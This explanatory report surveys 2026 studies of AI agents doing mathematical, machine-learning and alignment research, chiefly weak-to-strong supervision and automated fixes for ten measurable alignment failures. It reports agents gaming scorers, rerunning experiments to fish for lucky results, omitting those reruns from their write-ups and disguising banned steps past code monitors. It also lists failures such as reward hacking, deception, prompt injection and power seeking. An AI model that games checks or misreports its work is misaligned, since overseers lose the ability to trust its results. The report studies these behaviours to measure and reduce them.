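Axiom's agents had a great advantage because mathematicians had already found the proof and divided it into parts. For an open problem, someone first has to find lemmas that lead to the theorem, and a searcher could prove hundreds of correct lemmas without getting any closer to proving it.

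Even an exact check can apply to the wrong statement. Lean verifies the theorem that someone typed in, which may not be the one people care about. The first formal theorem in the Yang–Mills proof was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues had to devise stronger tests. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the Lean proof about four-dimensional spheres establishes the existence of one exotic sphere, not the infinitely many described in the papers.

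Many AI results have no formal check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The same post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

Theoretical physics contains both checkable and uncheckable problems. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected unpublished problems with known answers that would each take a leading expert about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) gives a higher figure, 49 out of 50, at less than three dollars per problem. It adds that some contributors found mistakes in their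 own answers after seeing that they differed from Astra's.

The Huxiu article contrasts this with quantum gravity, where experiments are far beyond current technology and AI has made no major discovery. This fits the argument about checking, but it is weak evidence because people have not solved quantum gravity either, so the problem may simply be harder.

### Small gains in machine learning

Machine learning lacks an exact check, but it has many numerical scores and many small improvements left to find. Of the roughly 700 changes Karpathy's agent tried in two days, about 20 helped, and their gains added up to 11%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. If every part of the training program had depended strongly on every other, the gains probably would not have added up so well. However, the agent kept only changes that worked together, so this is little evidence about the hundreds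 it rejected.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, has a longer history. Over 77 records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, or by about 4% per record on average. Some records cut the time by much more. In October 2024, a new optimiser called Muon, which changes how training adjusts a model, cut it by 21%, about as much as five average records combined. But Muon accounts for only about 7% of the total improvement in proportional terms, unless later gains depended on it.

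AI agents have done well at this kind of contest without inventing much. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested several models, without internet access, on a version where the goal was to reduce the number of training steps. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best all resembled ones already in the literature.

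### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group, tested invention more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to develop a new method for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after it has learned to predict text. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

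Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, counting only changes within the rules and comparing scores after similar amounts of training time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. On a generous reading, the figure was 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. The best of ten runs of an unchanged method will, on average, score about one and a half standard deviations above that method's mean, which can easily look like progress. Their reasoning shows they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

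Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results, even though the method was known to work. A rule of keeping only gains encourages this mistake. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when Owen and Bye gave it the paper, so the agents had trouble making a good idea work as well as finding one.

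This early test used a single human method, SDPO, as its standard. That standard is demanding because SDPO is a published success, and nobody knows how many human teams with the same 3,000 hours would have found something as good. Fable 5's result needs particular caution because Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

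### Answering an open research question

Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents no number to improve. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, and authors from the original papers were asked to grade the results like conference submissions. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data has shifted away from what a model was designed to handle.

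Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full web access. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems in their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on data shifts 1 out of 6.

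The trouble began when the agents' first ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on data shifts tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

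Neither agent started over, although each had days left and finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems that reviewed the work had pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, so they kept refining a poor solution instead of looking for a better one.

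Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. This may be because Epoch's agents could raise their scores by luck, while rerunning an experiment does little to persuade a critical reviewer.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The original authors had spent months on their work and used far more computing time than the agents did. Some members of the research team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design.

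The team repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. This makes it less likely that one model or a software fault caused them. Sol did find a dataset with real shifts, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial ones. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

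### Fast progress without new methods

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI speeds up AI research more than these results might suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's own models were accelerating the company's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

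The two sets of findings are compatible if much of AI progress comes from engineering and many small gains, both of which agents handle well. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly thought that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified scores.

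## Automated research on weak-to-strong supervision

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable AI model using only the judgements of a less capable one. It stands in for a future problem in which people will have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues chose it for their April 2026 experiment because a computer can score the results.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

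Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably check whether the code was safe or did what the user wanted. Their ratings would contain mistakes, and a model trained on them might learn those mistakes.

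Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, studied this by replacing the person with a small model and the future AI with a larger one. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train the weak model on correct answers, then use it to label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train the strong model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it does with a perfect teacher.

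The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the result from step 3. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would copy the teacher's mistakes and score 0. To score higher, the student has to learn the task and ignore the errors. This is possible because a large model may have learned how to do the task in its earlier training, in which case the teacher's labels only have to show which task is wanted.

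Burns and colleagues found that strong models nearly always outperformed their weak teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own answers, even where those answers contradicted the labels. But when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

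They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than today's models copy a small model's mistakes. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of text by people who can do the tasks in these tests, but no such text exists for tasks that people can't do.

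### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues used two open models. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. Both were small enough that each training run took under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, a kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

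Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trained the student on all the weak labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third drew on answers the student gave before training, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. The best of the four had a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own computing environment, and all had working code for the earlier methods, a shared forum and a shared code store. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers on another server, which returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted predictions. The best PGR reached 0.97 within five days and 800 agent-hours. In the example above, that would raise the student from 64.6% to 79.4%, when the maximum is 80%. The work cost about $18,000, or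 $22 per agent-hour.

The agents also gamed the scorer. They did this in enough ways on two other tasks, checking maths and checking code, that Wen and colleagues used only the chat task for hill climbing.

### What the agents found

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail has a PGR of 0.93. It relies on the fact that a good judge of two replies gives the same verdict whichever one comes first. The method works as follows:

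1. Show the untrained student every pair of replies in both orders and record its internal activity. Look for a pattern in that activity that sorts the pairs into two groups and gives consistent results when the order is reversed. This takes no labels, but it doesn't reveal which group is which, so use the majority of the weak labels to decide.
2. Compare the pattern's verdict on each pair with the teacher's label. If they agree, give the example a high weight. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so give it a very low weight.
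3. Train the student on a sample that favours the examples with high weights.
4. Make small random changes to the student and test it on 200 unlabelled examples. Move it towards the changes that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent when the order is reversed. Repeat this many times.
5. Do all of this from 16 random starts and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

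Step 4 is itself a kind of hill climbing. It can run without correct answers because it uses consistency as a proxy score.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each label. It bases this estimate on the teacher's confidence and on how strongly the untrained student leans towards one reply. If the teacher seems unreliable on a certain kind of example, the method relies more on the student's prediction. It trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the improved student to correct them again, and repeats the cycle once more.

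Some of the successful methods were close to ones people had already tried. One trains the student on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then continues on all of them with smaller adjustments. It reached a PGR of 0.68, while the researchers' version, which used only the confident labels, scored at most 0.23. Part of the difference may be luck, because the agents could try a method many times and keep the best run. But the result suggests that a few small changes could greatly improve a method that people had spent days tuning.

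Wen and colleagues describe five very different methods, all with a PGR above 0.6. This suggests that local optima were not the main obstacle, but the evidence is weak because the agents shared their results and the researchers picked the examples.

The agents also did more than keep adding techniques. Their methods became more complex early on, but later the PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed. The agents often removed parts of a method to see whether those parts mattered.

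### Why the starting points mattered

A person chose a different starting research direction for each of the nine agents. One direction, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 454*, was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". This gives the agent a rough area to explore but leaves it to work out a method.

Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions. These agents soon converged on a few kinds of method, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly than the directed agents and ended with a lower score, though Anthropic notes that it was still almost three times the human baseline, which puts it a little under 0.69. The undirected agents seem to have gathered around one fairly good local optimum and missed better ones.

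To measure the convergence, Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into 11 families and calculated their entropy. For nine agents, entropy is zero when all use the same family of methods and about 3.2 bits when each uses a different one. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team but not in the directed one. However, the researchers compared only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in scores could be due to chance.

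The nine agents are more likely to have converged because they were all the same model, and so tended to have the same first ideas, than because they copied one another. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on real research tasks, more than 20 runs on one task all produced versions of the same basic method under different names. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that adding more agents may not solve this. Copying is still a possible cause, since the agents could read one another's results, and fast sharing led everyone to the same solution in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. But the directed agents also shared their results and remained varied.

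A single agent can also narrow its search over time. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran automated research loops for 500 rounds on four language tasks. The agents kept editing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change they proposed fell by 50% to 70%.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave eight copies of an agent the same programming problem and the same starting point. The copies' best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps stayed wide even after much more computing. Each run mostly refined one type of solution. The researchers then tried stopping an agent at intervals and starting four new ones with its files but not its conversation history. The best of the four carried on. The table shows average results on 11 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every method had the same computing budget.

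| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One continuous run | 0.45 |
| Clear the history only | 0.55 |
| Try several continuations only | 0.57 |
| Do both | 0.71 |

Clearing the history doesn't change the task or the files, so the landscape stays the same. The improvement suggests that agents get stuck partly because of their own earlier reasoning. This problem is much easier to fix than a rugged landscape.

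More variety does not always help, though. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents, all using the same language model, on 18 machine learning tasks. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried barely correlated with its final score, and Chen and colleagues also found no link between breadth of ideas and hill-climbing performance. Zou and colleagues did find that agents tended to do slightly better if they moved farther from the starting code and kept to a few directions. This fits the weak-to-strong result fairly well, because each directed agent had one direction to pursue and the variety came from differences between agents.

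In the same study, a simple hill climber modelled on Karpathy's loop scored 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 scored by the best tree search, which explores several branches at once. The hill climber did best on tasks where small changes often helped and poorly where they rarely did. An agent that began as a hill climber and branched out only when it stopped improving scored 0.208. Helpful changes seem to be common in the weak-to-strong problem, since even the undirected team made large gains.

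### How much to plan in advance

Vague directions worked better for the agents than detailed ones. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for them to test, and they made much less progress. Many of the ideas were again versions of self-training. Others sounded sensible but failed in practice, and an agent committed to testing them could not switch to something better after an early bad result.

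Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. When they had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code and run the full training in that order, they would commit to a compute-heavy experiment before checking the assumption behind it. Agents free to choose their own steps ran a small test of the assumption first.

Wen and colleagues prefer agents that read training logs to evolutionary search. Like the findings on idea pools and workflows, this preference rests on development runs, not a full-scale comparison. Zou and colleagues provide some controlled evidence that supports it. An evolutionary system scored 0.151 on their tasks, below the simple hill climber. It tried the widest variety of solutions but stayed closest to the starting code. However, that system also uses a language model to propose its changes, so this was not a test of blind mutation.

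### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods from the chat task on checking maths and code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. That method relied on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

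They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasises this result, with a headline saying that the gains "vanished in production".

That is accurate, but the trial was very limited. According to Anthropic's summary, it tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it tested the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Nobody reports a production trial of the method that scored 0.97. The label-correcting method needs the student to have clear preferences of its own, and Sonnet 4 showed only weak ones when it had to answer with only the letter A or B. Wen and colleagues suspect that letting the model reason first would have worked better,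 but they did not try it.

Even so, these results show that how well a method works depends on the models and the data. The best method for one combination of model and dataset may be mediocre or poor for another. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend having agents hill climb on several datasets at once, then testing them on entirely new ones. They also warn that experiments on small models are a poor way to judge some ideas. For example, methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed in their experiments but might work on more capable models.

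### Was the comparison with people fair?

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large to be noise, but the researchers and the agents had different tasks. The researchers tuned four published methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code and were free to invent new methods. A person with the same freedom might have thought of training on the confident labels first and the rest afterwards.

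The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The costs may have been closer, since 112 hours at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers would come to $16,800, not counting computing. On these assumptions, the agents achieved much more on a similar budget.

The agents' score is also somewhat inflated, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, which is data used to guide the search. The PGR of 0.94 on maths is more convincing evidence that the best method works, because the agents did not develop it on that task.

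In a fairer comparison, several outside experts would try to invent methods using the same code, scoring server and budget. Running an ordinary automatic tuning program for the same number of trials would also help show how much of the gain came from the agents' ideas and how much from trying many things. Still, the experiment shows that agents can make large gains on an alignment problem that already has a score, at a price many research groups could afford.

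### Whether evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, meaning the data and scores that agents hill-climb on. Anthropic says only that this could happen. It suggests that agents might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, by running a very large number of cheap experiments.

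Their own experience supports this for problems like weak-to-strong supervision. They worked hard to make all three datasets difficult to cheat on, but only one was good enough for hill climbing. Finding ideas for that dataset cost $22 an hour. He and colleagues had similar trouble with their research loops, where the gains the agents saw were at least twice as large as those on separate tests.

But besides designing the evaluation, people chose the problem and the nine starting directions, and the directions made a large difference to the result. Clark thinks the real question is when machines will be able to propose good directions themselves. They may be able to soon, since the directions were only a few words long. Somebody still had to know which nine were worth trying, although a model could perhaps write such a list if asked to make every entry different.

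More effort may not be enough to solve the evaluation problem, although calling it a bottleneck suggests that it will be. Burns and colleagues had already found a way to score results for weak-to-strong supervision in 2023, but many alignment problems have no such score, and designing one may be most of the work. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated alignment research to be harder to spot than those in human research, partly because the agents optimise against the checks people use. Agents that share the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so nine of them agreeing on a result is much weaker evidence than nine independent researchers doing so.

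## Automated research on ten measurable alignment failures

Many alignment failures have published benchmarks, so a computer can score attempts to fix them. Chen and colleagues chose ten such failures for their August 2026 study and assigned a separate team of automated alignment researchers (AARs) to each. The table shows how many methods each team proposed and how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score its best method closed.

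| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods proposed | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how its work is scored | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 162 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing | 149 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that comes in disguise | 150 | 67% |
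| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 169 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Does harm or secretly acquires resources for a needless advantage | 125 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 177 | 39% |
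| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 216 | 26% |

The models were small, with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, the researchers picked a model that had plenty of room to improve and scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark. The results therefore apply to failures that were measurable and far from solved.

### How a team worked

All ten teams used the same loop of half-hour trials as the deception run, with five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first surveyed the literature on the failure. An AAR couldn't change its written description of a method after seeing the result. A monitor read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

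Each trial began in a fresh session. The AAR kept a file of its earlier attempts, but not the conversations behind them. This may have made the AARs less likely to get stuck, as clearing the history did for Cai and colleagues' agents.

The AARs' best method for reducing deception, for example, starts by recording the small model's answers to plain questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. It then trains the model to give the same answers under pressure, such as when a user offers a tip for the answer they want. Training on these examples alone could teach the model to contradict everything, so the method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one.

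### Why one failed benchmark sinks the score

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these results, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. The three imaginary methods below have the same ordinary average but very different geometric means.

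| Gap closed on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90%, 89%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 95%, 85%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues chose this rule so that a method had to change the model's behaviour generally to score well. The rule also creates a flat region in the search landscape, because every method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The AARs could still improve from there because the evaluator also gave them the result for each benchmark.

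The rule helps explain why sycophancy has the lowest score of the ten. The best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, so its overall score of 26% implies it closed less than 10% on the third.

The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction following. This check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The first version of the study said that the methods preserved general capability, and a later version says that they "largely" preserved it.

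### Whether the gains carried over

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the held-out benchmark. The gains from these methods persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Each held-out benchmark tests the same cause of failure in a different setting. A model may lie because a user pressures it or because it is following instructions, and Chen and colleagues treat these as separate problems. The results don't show that fixing one would fix the other.

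The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing tool that rates the worst thing a model does in an invented scenario, from 1 (safe) to 10. The new methods did better than the original models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns, but the size of the improvement varied. In three-turn audits, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, even though the two methods had closed similar shares of the gap on their benchmarks.

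Most of the improvement in the audits came early in the climb. The median deception method scored 5.4 in the audit, slightly better than the winner's 5.7, and the median prompt injection method scored 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may have been near their limit, or that progress may have continued too slowly to detect. They audited only four methods for each of these two failures, which is too few to tell.

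After the runs, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39, or 2.4%, for cheating. Most of these were reruns of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Most of the others imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned step. None of the 39 became the reported method for a failure. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

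### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On average, the AARs' best score passed the best human idea's score after 6.4 hours. The time ranged from almost nothing for reward hacking to 14.5 hours for jailbreaks.

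Five agents working for 6.4 hours use 32 agent-hours, which cost about $130 at the reported $4 an hour for model use. Eight hours of human work on a single idea cost up to $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used for training.

The people had no chance to test and improve their ideas, and on three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The AARs' score is also somewhat too high because it was the best of about 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

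The AARs' first ideas were not obviously better than the human ones, and their advantage seems to have come mostly from being able to try again. On deception, Anthropic reports that six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, but the best closed about 68%, and the AARs needed 9.7 hours to beat it. That idea and the AARs' winning method took the same basic approach, training the model to stand by its own honest answers.

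### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Petri audits provided the score. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent training methods.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This is a strong result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 optimised directly for the audit used in the comparison, while Anthropic's training also had to cover many other behaviours. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was trying to align (156 against 158 on an index of general capability), so the run provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

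### What the runs suggest about the landscape

Most teams settled on one kind of method. On seven of the ten failures, a single training technique accounted for at least 88% of the proposals. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the AARs switched to a different technique about halfway through, when it began to score better.

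Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run but limited the techniques the AARs could use. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Self-distillation trains it to match the probabilities a frozen copy of itself gives to each possible next word.

| What the AARs could use | Best gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
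| Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any permitted technique and data | 26.4% |

The AARs made at least 150 attempts under each restriction, and fine-tuning alone never got past 6%. They were climbing a low hill. The unrestricted team may have avoided it because published research had already described a better approach. Agents working on a new kind of failure would have no such research to guide them. However, each restriction had only one run, and results on sycophancy vary a lot between runs.

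Forcing the AARs to be more original had mixed effects. In two further runs, they could train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% in the ordinary run. On power seeking, both runs reached 41%. In the audits, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the ordinary runs may have missed good methods, but surprising methods were not reliably better.

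Chen and colleagues concluded that broader exploration did not lead to better scores, but their evidence is weak. They sorted the methods into families and found that variety stayed level or fell slightly while the best score kept rising. However, the best score so far can never fall, whatever happens to variety. Zou and colleagues' comparison of separate runs is a better test. On the nine tasks where helpful changes were common, they found a correlation of only 0.08 between breadth and improvement.

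Optimising for a single benchmark usually produced a narrow fix. One team optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. Its method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third, though it closed 69% on a fourth, which the team had never seen. Three larger teams each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference on average to the benchmarks they had not optimised for.

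The ten failures seem to be fairly separable, in that fixing one does not usually make another worse. In two week-long runs, twelve AARs tried to fix ten failures together (a somewhat different list from the one in the table) on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. About a third of the attempts on the smaller model and 62% of those on the larger one improved all ten.

The main conflict was between safety and helpfulness. On the smaller model, the best permitted method scored 21.6%. Another method scored 48% but was disqualified because it refused too many harmless requests. The rule against such refusals excluded many changes that would otherwise have raised the score.

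### Why different starting points helped in April but not in August

The April study found that agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. In August, Chen and colleagues tested whether human ideas would also help. They first compared 30 runs that each began with one human idea to 30 in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

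They then tried three kinds of five-AAR team on jailbreaks: one with no human ideas, one in which all five AARs shared a human idea, and one in which each AAR had a different human idea. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the differences were within the margin of error. The table lists the main differences between this experiment and Wen and colleagues' experiment in April.

| | April | August |
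|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Jailbreaks |
| Agents | Nine, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, running on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Starting point | A vague direction | A complete written method |
| Background material | Code for earlier methods | A survey of the literature |
| Score | One dataset | Several benchmarks combined |
| Teams of each kind | One | Seven |
| Variety of ideas | Lasted | Faded within about 20 methods |

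The last row may matter most, because the August experiment tested different starting points, while the April one also tested lasting variety. The August teams with five different ideas began with more variety than those sharing one (1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5, out of a maximum of 3). By the second half of the run, every kind of team was down to about 0.4 bits, the entropy when 92% of methods belong to one family and the rest to another. The April directions kept the agents' methods varied for much longer.

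The form of the advice may also have mattered. In Wen and colleagues' development runs, agents did worse with specific ideas than with vague directions. The AARs in August had to implement the human method faithfully before changing it, which used up trials if the method was poor.

Jailbreaks may also be an easier problem to start on. Researchers have studied them for years, and every team read a survey of that work, so even the teams without human ideas had good starting points. Opus 4.8 may need less guidance than Opus 4.6 did. Chance may also explain part of the April result.

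Rerunning the April problem with Opus 4.8, using several teams of each kind and both vague and specific directions, would distinguish between some of these explanations. Until then, the August result is a good reason to doubt that starting with a human idea improves this kind of search, but not to stop trying to keep agents' ideas varied.

### Why a rising curve does not show a smooth landscape

Reports on automated research usually plot the best score so far against time or the number of attempts. This curve never falls, because a worse attempt leaves the best score unchanged. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether AI can predict such curves, describes their usual shape as a staircase with long flat stretches and rare jumps.

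Blind guessing produces a similar staircase. Suppose 150 methods have scores drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. On average, the best score in the first quarter will be about 80% as high as the best of all 150. In Chen and colleagues' ten runs, the best score also reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter, so the shape of the curve can't tell us whether the AARs were guessing.

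*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of more than 10,000 logged experiments, gives two examples of the problem. Fixing four software bugs produced jumps in the best score, although the search itself had not improved. Picking at random from a pool of settings that AI agents had assembled also gave a rising curve, though it levelled off sooner than the agents' curve. The pool already contained good settings, so this result doesn't show that random search is better.

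With 150 random draws, a searcher should beat its previous best about five times, so 30 improvements would be hard to explain by luck. But they wouldn't show that the landscape is smooth, because an agent that is good at choosing distant ideas could make as many on a rugged one.

### Measuring ruggedness from research logs

A more direct measure is the correlation between the scores of neighbouring methods. Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and uncorrelated fitness landscapes and how to tell the difference*, gave this kind of correlation a central role in describing landscapes. Estimating the correlation from a research log takes four steps:

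1. Keep a record of every attempt, including the failures. The log in *Auto-FL-Research* (2026), for example, gives each attempt's score, running time and description, and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash.
2. Decide which methods are neighbours. The simplest rule is to count a method and the one it was adapted from. Alternatively, an AI judge can compare methods by how they work, as Cai and colleagues' judge did when it decided which of two programs was more like a third.
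3. Calculate the correlation between neighbours' scores, then repeat this for methods two steps apart, three steps apart and so on.
4. Rerun some methods unchanged to measure the noise. If the scores of identical methods have a correlation of 0.8 and those of neighbours 0.6, the correlation without noise is about 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

Chen and colleagues' study produced much of this material, including a score and a description for most of the 1,601 methods. Even the reruns that the monitor flagged as cheating would help estimate the noise.

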